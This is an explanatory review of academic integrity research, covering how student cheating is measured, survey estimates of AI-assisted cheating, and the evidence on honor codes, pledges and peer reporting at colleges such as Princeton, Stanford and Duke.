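# What academic integrity research predicts about norms for student AI use

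## What counts as cheating and how researchers measure it

Academic integrity research is the study of how often students cheat, why they do it and what discourages them. It goes back to the 1920s and for most of its history dealt with crib notes, copied answers and plagiarized essays. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have extended it to generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request.

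A university that wants its students to be honest about AI can have them sign an honor code, bring supervisors back into exam rooms, run software that tries to detect machine-written text, punish offenders more severely, or redesign assignments so that a chatbot is of little help. Researchers have tested most of these approaches on older forms of cheating, in some cases for decades. How well their results apply to a university in 2026 depends first on what they counted as cheating and how they measured it.

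Academic dishonesty, or cheating, means knowingly breaking the rules of academic work to gain an unfair advantage, whether by copying, plagiarism or unauthorized help. AI assistance is a form of help, so having a chatbot explain a theorem or propose an outline is cheating only where an instructor's rule forbids it. Igor Chirikov, who studies higher education at the University of California, Berkeley, told Kapoor in an interview for the university that some instructors allow AI throughout a course, including on exams, while others ban it completely.

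For that reason, the number of students who use AI is a poor guide to how many cheat. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, report a December 2025 poll for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a UK think tank, in which 94% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates said they had used generative AI to help with assessed work. They add that universities now encourage or require many students to do so. Denkin (2024), in *On Perception of Prevalence of Cheating and Usage of Generative AI*, surveyed teaching staff in one department at Uppsala University in Sweden. Most of them thought AI use was widespread among students but did not equate it with cheating.

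Older rules do not always settle whether AI use is cheating. *AI Doesn’t Drive Student Cheating. It Just Hitches a Ride* (Sarat, 2026) quotes Harvard's policy, which covers cheating on exams and problem sets, falsifying data, and passing off the ideas or language "of someone else" as one's own. The drafters of such rules never had to consider whether a chatbot is "someone else", so an instructor who wants a clear answer has to write one. The definition also requires that the student know about the rule, and students are often unsure what a given rule covers.

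Whether students follow a rule depends partly on their beliefs about each other, and researchers distinguish two kinds. A descriptive norm is what people believe others do, while an injunctive norm is what they believe others approve or disapprove of. A student can think that most classmates have chatbots write their essays and also that those classmates would be ashamed to admit it.

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) measured a descriptive norm in *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey from the fall of 2025. Of 1,458 US teenagers, 59% thought that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, and 14% thought that this happened rarely or never. The 59% rose to 76% among teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork. Inside Higher Ed reported that four in ten college students think cheating in general happens somewhat or very often at their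 college. These figures measure perceptions rather than cheating rates, and most students at a school can believe that cheating is routine even if only a few do it.

Stephenson and Armstrong came close to measuring an injunctive norm when they asked students which uses of AI in assessed work were acceptable. They found that 58% accepted having a chatbot explain concepts and 15% accepted putting its text straight into the work. These are students' own opinions, whereas the injunctive norm is what each student believes everyone else thinks, and that belief can be quite wrong.

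### Cheating rates before ChatGPT

Charles Bird wrote about how to detect cheating in objective examinations as early as 1927, but the sociologist William Bowers ran the first large survey. In 1963 he questioned more than 5,000 students at 99 American colleges, and about three-quarters admitted having cheated at least once. His report, *Student dishonesty and its control in college* (1964), also covered where students cheated, what they valued and how their colleges tried to control cheating.

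Donald McCabe, a management professor at Rutgers University, took up the work in 1990 and continued it for more than two decades. He first found that the share of students admitting at least one violation was slightly lower than in 1963, a result that "surprises nearly everyone who hears it," he said in a remark quoted in Schulman's *Cheating Themselves*. In 1993 he surveyed 1,800 students at nine of the colleges Bowers had studied. The overall rate there had risen slightly since 1963, and the most blatant kinds of exam cheating had risen much more.

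The largest change was in unauthorized collaboration. According to Schulman's article, published by Santa Clara University, 11% of students in 1963 admitted collaborating on assignments when the professor had explicitly forbidden it, compared with 49% in 1993. Professors had made group work a staple of their courses in those thirty years, so students had more practice at collaborating and more occasions when doing so was against the rules. Students may also have become less scrupulous. Collaboration is the closest older parallel to AI help because both are ordinary ways of studying that become offenses when an instructor forbids them.

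McCabe's later surveys covered many more campuses. For the academic year 2004–05, *Research examines cheating* (2005), an article in Notre Dame's student newspaper, The Observer, reports that 20% of undergraduates at 67 colleges, including Notre Dame, admitted cheating on tests and 42% on written work. The pooled figures for more than 71,000 undergraduates surveyed between 2002 and 2015 are 39% for exams and 62% for written assignments. The pooled exam figure is about twice as high, even though both sets of numbers come from the same research program and overlapping years. The most likely reason is that the two calculations counted different behaviors as cheating.

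McCabe also co-founded the International Center for Academic Integrity (ICAI), which carries on his surveys. According to ICAI's *Facts & Statistics*, more than 60% of the university students he surveyed admitted to some form of cheating. Of the more than 70,000 American high school students he surveyed, 64% admitted cheating on a test, 58% admitted plagiarism, and 95% admitted some form of cheating, counting copied homework. In March 2020, ICAI's researchers tested an updated questionnaire on 840 students at five institutions, ranging from a small liberal arts college to two large public universities. Sarat reports that 32% of those students had cheated in some way on an exam, the last well-known American figure from before both the pandemic and chatbots.

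Cheating rates such as 32%, 60% and 95% can all be accurate because they depend on what researchers ask. When Bernard Whitley reviewed 107 studies in 1998, he found rates of self-reported cheating between 9% and 95%, with a mean of 70%. A researcher who asks about twenty behaviors over a whole college career will get a far higher rate than one who asks about crib notes in the past semester. These rates also count a student who once copied a lab partner's data the same as one who cheats every week. Christopher Small, an academic resources specialist, told Inside Higher Ed that the students in McCabe's 60% had cheated at some point, not all the time. How often students cheat probably matters more to a university than how many have cheated, but few of the well-known figures measure it.

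### How each method errs

Almost all of these figures are self-reported. Researchers promise students anonymity and ask how often they have engaged in each behavior on a list. McCabe knew the method's weakness, and he told The Observer that researchers who rely on it want students "to be honest about their dishonesty." He also thought that moving the survey to the web had made students even warier. Admitted cheating fell in most categories over the life of his project, but some of that decline may reflect students' growing caution about admitting to it online.

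AI has made cheating harder to measure, because the offense is new and the penalties are uncertain. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), a pilot study, examined whether students would admit to such cheating in a survey, whether those who did would agree to an interview, and how best to deliver such questions. It set aside the question of how common the cheating is.

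Students' answers also depend on how a question is worded, as McClough and Heinfeldt (2023) found in *An Empirical Examination of Undergraduate Academic Dishonesty*, a study at a small Midwestern university. People who would never call themselves cheaters will say that they have looked at a friend's problem set. Questions about specific acts can also lead researchers to overcount cheating. A student may truthfully say that she used AI on graded work in a course that allowed it, and a careless analyst will count her as a cheater.

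Under-reporting distorts comparisons between groups less than it distorts estimates of how many students cheat. Suppose 60% of students cheat at one college and 30% at another, and a third of the cheaters at each deny it. A survey will show 40% and 20%, which are both too low, but the first college's rate will still be twice the second's. The comparison fails if students at one college are more ashamed to admit cheating than students at the other. Most of what researchers know about honor codes, including that students report less cheating at colleges that have them, comes from such comparisons.

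A list experiment estimates how common a sensitive behavior is without any respondent admitting to it individually. The researcher divides the students at random into two groups. Students in one group read, say, four harmless statements ("I have overslept and missed a class", "I have changed my major") and report how many are true of them, without saying which. Students in the other group do the same with those four statements and a fifth: "I have submitted work written by AI when I knew that it was not allowed." Because the groups are random, the four harmless statements should be true equally often in both, and any difference between the average counts must come from the fifth.

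For example, if the group with four statements averaged 1.80 and the group with five averaged 1.89, the difference of 0.09 would mean that an estimated 9% of students have submitted forbidden AI work. Nobody, including the researcher, could tell which students they are.

This arithmetic works only if the extra statement doesn't change how students count the other four and if students count honestly. If all five statements are true of a student, answering "five" would give her away, so she may answer "four" instead, which leads to underestimates. Researchers try to prevent this by choosing four harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

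The method also needs a very large sample, because the answers to the harmless statements add noise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, then with 1,000 students per group the standard error of the difference is √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 0.045. The 95% confidence interval around the 9% then runs from roughly 0% to 18%, which is too wide for most purposes. With 47,500 students per group, the margin shrinks to about 1.3 percentage points either way. A direct question put to only 2,000 students would be just as precise if they all told the truth. Researchers therefore have to choose between direct questions, which give a precise figure that is probably too low, and this method, which is closer to the truth on average but imprecise unless the survey is very large.

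Examiners can estimate copying without asking students if they have the answer sheets and a seating plan. They count the answers, especially wrong ones, that pairs of students have in common on a multiple-choice exam, then compare pairs who sat side by side with pairs who sat far apart. If distant pairs share two wrong answers on average and neighbors share three, some of the neighbors were probably copying. Friends who studied together may make the same mistakes and choose to sit together, which inflates the estimate unless the examiner assigned the seats. The method detects only copying between neighbors, so it misses a student who sends photos of the questions to a chatbot, and it doesn't work for take-home essays.

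Universities also keep records of misconduct cases, but these count only what somebody noticed, reported and managed to prove. A Guardian investigation summarized by EdScoop (2025) found that proven or recorded AI cases at UK universities rose from 1.6 per 1,000 students in 2022–23 to 5.1 in 2023–24 and then to 7.5, while cases of traditional plagiarism fell. In the 2025 edition of Stephenson and Armstrong's poll, 8% of UK undergraduates said they had put AI text directly into assessed work, about ten times the latest case rate. Some of those students had permission, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

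A change in case numbers is just as hard to interpret. A rise can mean more cheating, more suspicion among staff, or a simpler reporting form. Reported misconduct at Ohio State University rose by 57% between 2014 and 2018, well before ChatGPT, and Sarat thinks even this understates the problem, since most cases never reach an investigator. AI probably widens the gap between actual and reported cheating. Chirikov points out that an instructor who suspects plagiarism can look for the source, while one who suspects a chatbot may spend a long time trying to prove it. Denkin found that Uppsala's investigations from 2004 to 2023 agreed with his survey of teachers, who believed that cheating was not very common but was increasing. This agreement is weaker evidence if the teachers who hold this view also start the investigations.

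Some instructors have recently tried another indirect measure, which is to remove access to AI and see how far scores fall. The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* describes a class taught by a professor named Serrano at Brown University, where the results of an in-person exam suggested that about half of what students had appeared to know depended on AI. It was one class in one term. Students usually do worse on a timed, in-person exam than at home with their notes, so some of the drop would have happened without AI, and some of the AI use behind the earlier scores may have been within the rules.

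### How common AI cheating is

Chirikov and colleagues at Berkeley, the University of Technology Sydney and Cornell University published the largest study of the question in *Science* in May 2026. They used a survey run by a consortium of research universities. More than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public research universities in the United States answered it in spring 2024. About two-thirds of the students used generative AI, and almost 40% used it at least monthly. The researchers asked about cheating indirectly to make it easier for students to answer honestly about a sensitive behavior, which is also why other researchers run list experiments.

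They estimate that at least 9% of the students who used AI had cheated with it. Since a third of the respondents did not use AI, that is about 6% of everyone surveyed.

Among students who used AI every day, 26% had cheated with it, compared with 7% of those who used it monthly. Chirikov is cautious about interpreting this difference. Frequent use may lead students to cheat because, as he told Kapoor, a grammar tool is now one click away from a rewrite of the whole piece. Or students who are inclined to cheat may use the tools more. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

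He also gives reasons to think the estimate is low. The data are from early in the spread of AI, and he describes them as "from a past life already." The indirect question protects students who know they broke a rule but misses those who did not realize it, and he thinks students find it hard to recognize forbidden use. Under the definition given earlier, a student who honestly misread the rules has not cheated, so this omission matters less for measuring cheating than for measuring how much work students hand over to chatbots.

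Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell, who study biology education at Arizona State University, objected more strongly in *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (Times Higher Education, 2026). They point out that the survey asked about submitting AI-generated content as one's own while knowing that it might not be allowed. A student who asks a chatbot for the answers to multiple-choice homework has submitted no generated content and may well answer no. Large biology courses rely on multiple-choice questions, so the low rate among biology students (5%) may reflect the form of their assessments more than their honesty. Computer science, business and journalism students hand in code, case analyses and articles, which clearly fall under the survey question.

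Chan and Brownell also call the data "immediately obsolete" for current decisions about teaching because the technology has changed so much. Chatbots became able to work with images and audio in May 2024, partway through the survey, and models that reason through problems followed in September 2024, making many supposedly AI-proof tasks vulnerable. Chan and Brownell seem right about the level of cheating and the ranking of disciplines. The link between how often students use AI and whether they cheat with it is harder to dismiss, and it gives a rough idea of how the level may have changed. By April 2026 one in five US college students used AI in their coursework every day, according to a Gallup and Lumina Foundation poll in Semafor's *US college students using AI despite school restrictions* (2026). If 26% of daily users still cheated with it, they alone would make up about 5% of all students,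 nearly the share who cheated with AI in 2024. This estimate assumes that newer daily users behave like the early ones, and it is too high if the early ones were simply the students most inclined to cheat.

Surveys of American high schools are more reassuring. Victor Lee and Denise Pope of Stanford University could compare cheating before and after ChatGPT's release because some of the schools they worked with had already answered the same questions. *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating* (Spector, 2023), an interview for the Stanford Graduate School of Education, reported their early finding that cheating had stayed about the same or fallen slightly. Lee warned that this might change as students got to know the technology. The full analysis of three schools, *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), again showed that overall cheating was relatively stable, though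 some kinds had changed more than others.

In a follow-up study, *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,354 students at six high schools between February and May 2024. Hudson, in *Academic integrity is a practice, not a policy*, quotes the study's overall cheating rate as 72.06%, which is in line with earlier surveys. More than half of the students would allow chatbots at least sometimes for ideas and explanations, but 83% said that schools should never allow them for completing entire assignments.

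Hudson, who advises schools on AI, presented these results at a talk, and a teacher told him afterwards, "That data just doesn't feel right to me." The researchers and the teacher may both be right. An overall rate is the share of students who did at least one thing on a list. A student who used to copy a friend's chemistry homework and now gets the answers from a chatbot was in the 72% before and still is, and so is one who used to cheat once a term and now cheats every night. Where most students already cheat in some way, a new method can change how and how often they cheat without changing the overall rate much.

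Students seem to be moving some of their cheating from friends to AI. Challenge Success, a nonprofit affiliated with Stanford's education school, has asked high school students since early 2024 how often they use a chatbot as an unauthorized aid. Its *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) compares answers from 13,524 students in early 2024, 22,460 in the following school year and 6,499 in the fall of 2025. Most kinds of cheating were stable, but unauthorized use of AI rose slightly, copying homework fell a little, and working together against instructions fell more. These shifts are small and come from self-reports by separate groups of students. The first wave also came more than a year after ChatGPT's release, when some of the change may already have happened.

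McClain and colleagues found that 10% of US teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help in the fall of 2025, while 45% had not used one for schoolwork at all.

More British undergraduates are putting AI-generated text straight into assessed work. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 12% had done so, up from 8% a year earlier and 3% in 2024. The margin of error is about three points, so the latest increase could be partly chance, but the rise since 2024 is too large for that. Kortext, which sponsors the poll, sells AI study tools. More importantly, Stephenson and Armstrong asked students what they had done, not whether it was allowed, so the 12% measures behavior that is usually but not always cheating.

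Another British survey, led from Edinburgh Napier University, asked more than 6,000 students at seven universities about using AI when it was forbidden. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reported in July that 67% of students who used AI in their studies said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to. Among habitual users, 5.2% admitted using it "most of the time" or "always" when they knew it was forbidden. The 5.2% excludes students who break the rule only occasionally, and the 67% reflects a stated intention, which is easy for a student to give.

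The same survey found that 32% of students did not use AI for their studies, but Stephenson and Armstrong found that only 6% had not used it for assessed work. The gap is far larger than sampling error. Stephenson and Armstrong gave students a list of specific uses to tick, including minor ones such as searching the internet, and people remember more when prompted by a list. Students who dislike AI may also have been more willing to answer a survey about their views on it. If two polls of students in the same country, taken months apart, can differ this much on an activity that is mostly allowed, a difference of a few points between two estimates of cheating means very little.

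YouGov asked UK students both what they had done with AI and whether they thought it acceptable, which comes closer to separating cheating from permitted use. In YouGov's *How are UK students really using AI*, 30% of those who used AI thought their marks were better for it, and 48% thought their marks were about the same. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students 'believe AI-assisted work will go undetected'* reports that about 5% of AI users had submitted graded work that was entirely AI-generated and unedited, 12% to 13% had generated work and then edited it, and 19% to 20% had used AI to create sections of graded work. Between 41% and 58% of the students who had done each of these called it unacceptable, depending on the use. Applying those shares to the students who had AI write sections suggests that 8% to 12% of AI users had done something with graded work that they themselves considered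 wrong. Chirikov and colleagues' 9% falls inside that range, although they asked a different question, by a different method, in another country.

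## Honor codes and the survey evidence for them

American colleges had honor codes long before anyone surveyed students about cheating. The University of Virginia established its code in 1842, according to The Dartmouth's *Consensus grows on faculty role in preventing dishonesty* (2002). Merhar, Fash and Kuncel (2024) write in the *Journal of Character & Leadership Development* that students first used codes to defend their reputations, colleges later used them to weed out students they did not want, and codes became a way to stop academic cheating only after that.

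A traditional honor code combines a signed pledge, student-run hearings, unsupervised exams and often a duty to report cheating. According to BestColleges' *College Honor Codes Evolve to Meet the Times*, these codes were common at single-sex colleges and military academies, which were small and had strong traditions.

### How a code is supposed to work

The pledge is a promise not to cheat. Some colleges have students sign it once, when they arrive, and others have them sign it on every test and paper. Signing makes it harder for a student to claim later that she didn't know the rules, and a pledge on the exam paper reminds her of them when she might be tempted to cheat.

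At a hearing, a panel of students decides whether an accused classmate broke the code. People tend to regard a rule they enforce themselves as their own, and the accused has to answer to other students, whose opinion probably matters more to him than a dean's.

In an unsupervised exam, the professor hands out the questions and leaves the room. This shows students that the college trusts them, and they could lose that trust if cheating spreads. Because no staff are present, the duty to report cheating makes the other students responsible for monitoring the exam. If they stop reporting each other, as students at Stanford and Princeton largely have, the exam is effectively unmonitored.

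Punishment matters too, since a single violation of a traditional code can mean permanent expulsion. In *Cheating and Honor*, a look back at his research, McCabe (2024) recalls his years as a student at Princeton in the early 1960s. When he later asked roughly a hundred of his classmates about cheating there, only one knew of even an attempt. McCabe remained a strong supporter of honor codes, but he thought fear of dismissal had kept him and most of his classmates honest. Princeton's code covered only tests taken in class. Students wanted it to cover their written work, but the administration resisted.

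A modified honor code keeps the student involvement and promotion of integrity found in traditional codes, but usually leaves out unsupervised exams and the duty to report cheating. Gary Pavela and a group of students at the University of Maryland designed an early one by keeping the parts of traditional codes that they thought worked. Santa Clara University's *Do Honor Codes Work* lists these as student leadership, serious penalties short of automatic expulsion, and education. A student who cheats at Maryland gets an "XF" on the transcript, for failure due to academic dishonesty. She can remove the X by taking a seminar on academic integrity, but the F stays.

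Many codes fall between the two types. According to Inside Higher Ed, modified codes typically leave unsupervised exams optional. In his surveys, McCabe counted a college as having a code if it had at least two of the four traditional parts and some elements of a third. His "code colleges" may therefore have supervised exams or no duty to report.

### Code and non-code colleges compared

In his 1963 survey, Bowers found that students at colleges with honor codes admitted less cheating than students elsewhere. McCabe and Treviño (1993) tested this in *Academic dishonesty*, using answers from 6,096 students at 31 colleges, 14 of which had codes. Goodwin (2007) reports their results in *Exploring the Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Students' Understanding*, a dissertation on Maryland's code: 57% of students at the code colleges admitted cheating, compared with 78% at the others.

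McCabe and Treviño studied nine state universities and reported in 1997 that students' surroundings influenced cheating more than personal traits such as age and grades did. McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield (2001) reached the same conclusion from a decade of research in *Cheating in academic institutions*. Students' beliefs about their peers' behavior had the most influence, though honor codes and similar programs could also make a significant difference.

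The same three researchers repeated the comparison in 2002 at 21 colleges and universities and included modified codes. Students at colleges with modified codes admitted to less cheating than students at colleges with no code. In McCabe's overall ranking, colleges with traditional codes have the least cheating, followed by those with modified codes and then those with no code.

The most quoted figures come from McCabe's 2005 report on more than 12,000 students at 48 campuses. *Academic integrity on college campuses* (Williams, Tanner and colleagues, 2012) summarizes them as showing up to 50% less cheating on tests at colleges with codes, and a quarter to a third less on written assignments. The rate of serious test cheating in the past year was 23% at colleges with traditional codes and 45% at colleges with none.

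Generative AI mostly threatens written work and problem sets, so the smaller of these two differences is the relevant one. More detailed tables from two of McCabe's surveys show how much the gap varies by type of cheating. Kansas State University's *Student Academic Dishonesty Survey Preliminary Report* gives figures from fall 1999, and *Academic Integrity in Undergraduate Life at Duke University* (Ruderman and Kiss, 2006) gives figures from fall 2005. The table shows the percentage of students who admitted cheating in each way at least once.

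| Behavior | 1999, code | 1999, no code | 2005, code | 2005, no code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying on a test with the other student's knowledge | 8 | 20 | – | – |
| Getting questions or answers from someone who had taken the test | 33 | 53 | 8 | 21 |
| Turning in work done by someone else | 5 | 8 | – | – |
| Copying a few sentences without a footnote (2005: electronic sources only) | 36 | 45 | 28 | 35 |
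| Working with others when told to work alone | 39 | 48 | 24 | 40 |
| Getting substantial help that was not permitted | 23 | 26 | 21 | 28 |
| Falsifying lab data (1999: lab or research data) | 28 | 22 | 11 | 21 |

The gap between colleges with and without honor codes is widest for cheating on tests. In 1999, students at code colleges were 60% less likely to have copied on a test with a classmate's cooperation, but only 12% less likely to have had forbidden help on an assignment, the behavior closest to asking a chatbot. By 2005 the gap for forbidden help had grown to 25%. Turning in someone else's work, the nearest older equivalent of submitting a chatbot's essay, was 38% less common at code colleges in 1999, but few students admitted to it, so the difference was only three percentage points.

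Figures for a single behavior can be unreliable, as the row on lab data suggests. Students at code colleges falsified data more often than students elsewhere in 1999 and about half as often in 2005. A real reversal in six years seems unlikely, and McCabe surveyed a different set of colleges each time. Only three of the 15 code colleges in 2005 had also taken part in 2000.

The 1999 survey also suggests that codes may work more through students' understanding of the rules and sense of responsibility than through fear of getting caught. At code colleges, 28% of students thought that students understood the rules poorly, compared with 43% elsewhere, and 53% thought that students should be responsible for monitoring each other, compared with 32%. Students at code colleges did not see cheating as riskier: 49% rated the chance of getting caught as low or very low, compared with 48% elsewhere, and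 8% expected the college to expel a student convicted of cheating on a major test, compared with 14%.

### Are the codes the cause?

Barnard-Brak, Schmidt and Wei (2013) point out that research on honor codes has relied on correlational designs, which cannot show cause and effect. Colleges with codes differ from other colleges in many ways besides the code. They are often small, selective and residential, so students know each other and have a lot to lose.

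The way McCabe and Treviño recruited colleges in 1993 probably made this worse. They started with 33 institutions that had taken part in a 1988 conference at Princeton on honor systems, and the 14 code colleges were those willing to be surveyed. A college that sends people to such a conference and then lets researchers check how its own system is working is likely to take its code seriously.

Students also choose their colleges, and McCabe came to think that codes attracted students who did not cheat, while those with strong pro-cheating attitudes seemed to look for colleges without codes. If honest students prefer colleges with codes, those colleges would report less cheating, as the surveys show, even if codes changed no one's behavior. Other colleges would then have fewer honest students and higher rates of cheating. A new code might therefore improve one college's figures without reducing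 cheating among students as a whole.

Students who risk expulsion may also be less willing to admit cheating. But for this to explain the 2005 figures, about half the cheaters at code colleges would have had to deny it while every cheater elsewhere confessed.

Asking students what they have seen others do avoids some of this problem. In 2005, 23% of students at colleges with honor codes said they had seen someone cheat on a test, compared with 42% at colleges without them. However, if a code requires students to report cheating, a student who admits to having seen it and not reported it is also admitting to a violation.

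A better test follows one university as it adopts a code. Duke University introduced a new honor code in fall 2003, and Ruderman and Kiss compare surveys from 1995, 2000 and 2005. Between 2000 and 2005, the share of students who admitted to unauthorized collaboration fell from 45% to 29%, and the share who got questions or answers from someone who had taken the test fell from 24% to 8%.

Not all of this is due to the code. The share of students who reported passing on test questions had already fallen from 36% to 24% between 1995 and 2000. The 2005 survey was on the web, where students may admit less, and only 31% of the upper-class students invited took it. It asked about their whole time at Duke, so the seniors' answers included a year before the code. McCabe told Duke that, of the two other code colleges he had surveyed in both years, one had run a similar integrity campaign and had an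 almost identical drop in passing on test questions and faking bibliographies. The other had not run a campaign and had a smaller drop. This suggests that such campaigns help, but the comparison covers only three colleges.

The share of Duke students who had received substantial forbidden help hardly changed, from 23% in 1995 to between 21% and 22% in both later surveys.

Researchers have studied other universities that strengthened their codes, but mostly by measuring something other than cheating. In *Faculty Observables and Self-Reported Responsiveness to Academic Dishonesty*, Burrus, Jones and colleagues (2015) surveyed professors about how vigilant they were in detecting and punishing cheating, before and after their institution introduced a pledge, a student honor board and a way to track repeat offenders in 2009. *Honor Codes and Perceptions of Cheating*, a 2026 article in the *Journal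 of Economics and Finance Education*, examines a university that moved toward a traditional code. It suggests that more vigilant students may reduce cheating by making punishment more certain. That is possible, but in McCabe's 1999 survey, students at code colleges thought they were no more likely to get caught than students elsewhere did, and only 6% had ever reported anyone, compared with 5% elsewhere.

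The few experiments have mostly tested pledges on their own. Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues tested an honor code and a stern warning in a 409-student online course, in *Measuring and Maximizing the Effectiveness of Honor Codes in Online Courses*. The warning reduced cheating significantly, while the honor code had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

### Culture and campus size

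McCabe later gave honor codes less of the credit. He told The Observer in 2005 that he had been "a great believer that honor codes would explain cheating on all campuses" but had been wrong. He said the most important factor was a college's "cheating culture", meaning how often students cheat, how they view cheating and how far they accept it. The Hoya's *Professor discusses research trends in cheating on college campuses* reports his similar view that some colleges without a code had created a culture that did not tolerate cheating, while some with a code had not. He still thought a code made it easier to create such a culture.

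He had reached this view partly by reading students' comments. More than 1,700 students at 31 colleges had written them at the end of a survey he ran with Treviño and Butterfield. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the three researchers concluded in their 1999 analysis of these comments that the improvements came more from what surrounds a code, such as discussions, efforts to promote integrity and a better campus culture, than from the code itself.

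Codes also seem weaker on large campuses, where a student may not know anyone else in the lecture hall. Hall interviewed students, professors and staff at three state universities and concluded that an honor code was "only a mild deterrent" and that students cheated more when they thought the campus tolerated it. Goodwin interviewed 15 students at Maryland, the home of the modified code. They liked the code but did not think it directly affected their behavior or their peers', and said professors and other students had more influence. All 15 said they had not cheated in college. The code may still have helped shape what the professors and other students did, which would be hard for anyone to notice while studying there.

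A long-standing honor code does not guarantee that students will be honest about written work. In 2001, the University of Virginia, whose code dates from 1842, investigated more than 120 students and recent graduates for plagiarism in a popular introductory physics course. A professor started the investigation, which was the largest for plagiarism in the university's history. Commenting on Middlebury College's review of its code, McCabe warned that colleges get into trouble when administrators stop working on a code and assume it will keep working by itself.

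### Believing in a code and having one

The newest survey often cited in favor of codes is from Texas A&M University, which has a modified code. Its pledge says that an "Aggie" (a Texas A&M student) does not lie, cheat, steal or tolerate those who do. For *Ethical sensitivities, perceptions of integrity, honor pledges, and cheating in higher education* (2025), Bennett, Odom and colleagues asked students in fall 2021 how much they valued the pledge, from 0 to 10, and whether they had cheated in online courses during the pandemic. Students who valued it more were less likely to report having cheated, with an odds ratio of 0.36.

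Each extra point in a student's rating of the pledge multiplies the odds of having cheated by 0.36. If a student who rates the pledge at 7 has a 50% chance of having cheated (odds of 1 to 1), an otherwise similar student who rates it at 8 has odds of 0.36 to 1, or a chance of about 26%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.15 to 0.89, so the second student's chance could be anywhere from 13% to 47%.

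Bennett and colleagues had only 78 respondents, and the model behind the 0.36 used seven predictors and only about 50 students. For another predictor, the use of unauthorized sources for term papers, the model produced an odds ratio of more than two billion. An odds ratio that large is a sign that the model had too few students for its number of predictors.

A larger survey of the same kind would still not show that codes work, because Bennett and colleagues compared students with different beliefs at one university, where everyone had the same code. Students who already care about honesty will probably value the pledge, and they would probably cheat less even without a code. A student who has cheated may also decide afterwards that the pledge never meant much.

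Texas A&M's experience when teaching moved online is more informative about the code itself. The university's honor office recorded 621 cases of misconduct in the year to August 2020 and 1,330 in roughly the next nine months, under the same code, when far more students were working alone at their computers. Some of the increase may be due to staff looking harder for misconduct, but the increase gives no reason to think that the pledge kept unsupervised students honest.

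### What a college can reproduce for work done at a laptop

Two of the four traditional parts of an honor code, unsupervised exams and the duty to report cheating, depend on students being in a room together. Students can see someone copying from a neighbor in an exam, and may disapprove or report it. They usually don't see someone pasting a question into a chatbot, so they have little to report. Removing the supervisor doesn't show trust in students when the work is a take-home essay, because nobody has ever supervised those.

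Relying on an honor code to deal with cheating may also do harm. *Faculty and academic integrity* surveyed professors at colleges with and without codes. Those at code colleges were more willing to leave monitoring and discipline to the system, while those elsewhere were more likely to try to catch cheaters themselves. Leaving it to the system is reasonable where students watch each other, but they may not be able to see their classmates using AI.

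A college can easily have students sign a pledge for every essay, though experiments give little reason to expect the signature alone to reduce cheating much. It can also have students hear cases about AI use. A student panel may be better than a dean at judging what classmates understood the rules to be, but it will have the same difficulty proving that a chatbot wrote an essay.

A shared understanding of the rules is probably the easiest part of a strong honor code to extend to AI. When McCabe asked students why people cheat, their two most common answers were that they had to get an A and that professors had not made the rules clear. At a college with an honor code, the ban on copying in exams is the same in every course, but rules about AI usually differ between instructors. A college that wants the benefit of a code may therefore have to agree on a default AI rule and have students help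 write it.

Clear rules may not be enough to prevent cheating. At Duke, 45% of engineering students said their instructors often discussed the guidelines for group work, compared with 29% of arts and sciences students. Yet 31% of the engineering students admitted unauthorized collaboration, compared with 28% of the others. Engineering students probably do more group work, which gives them more opportunities to break the rules. About half the students in both schools also considered such collaboration trivial or not cheating at all, and nearly half the professors agreed. If students and professors come to see forbidden AI help the same way, explaining the rule more often probably won't change much.

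McCabe's figures for written work give a rough upper limit on what to expect. If a code reduced AI cheating by a quarter to a third, the share of AI users who cheated would fall from the 9% in Chirikov and colleagues' 2024 survey to 6% or 7%. Some of the difference McCabe found is due to the kinds of colleges and students that have codes, and forbidden help, the closest parallel to AI, hardly changed when Duke adopted a code. A reduction of a tenth or less seems more likely at a large university that introduces a code now. A small residential college might do better, especially if its students already disapprove of handing in a chatbot's work.

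## Peer reporting and the return of supervised exams

Unsupervised exams depend on students reporting each other's cheating. Stanford and Princeton, two of the best-known universities with such exams, stopped relying on this in 2026. Stanford now lets instructors proctor in-person exams, and Princeton requires them to. AI was a factor in both decisions, but students at both universities rarely reported each other even before ChatGPT.

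### The bargain

Princeton's honor system dates from 1893. Students pledge on every exam paper that they have kept to the code, and they must report suspected violations to the student-run Honor Committee. In *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations*, a proposal to change the system, deans Jarrett and Gordin (2026) explain that the faculty treated the duty to report as a replacement for supervision. The committee's constitution doesn't mention supervision. The ban on proctors was in the faculty's own rules, so professors could end it by rewriting one line.

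Stanford students wrote their honor code in 1921. According to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate discusses Stanford’s Honor Code and Fundamental Standard*, students promised to take an active part in making sure that others followed the code, and the faculty showed confidence in them by not proctoring exams.

The bargain can work even if most witnesses keep quiet. If three students see someone cheat and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, which would worry most cheaters. If each has only a 2% chance, that falls to 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. Surveys at Princeton and the University of Virginia suggest that each witness's real chance of reporting is below 3%.

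### Why witnesses stay silent

To report a cheater, a student has to see the act, recognize it as cheating and be willing to name someone. Seeing it was never easy, because the witnesses are taking the same timed exam. Phones with AI have made it harder. Jarrett and Gordin write that cheating on a small device looks different from older kinds of cheating and is much harder for other students to observe.

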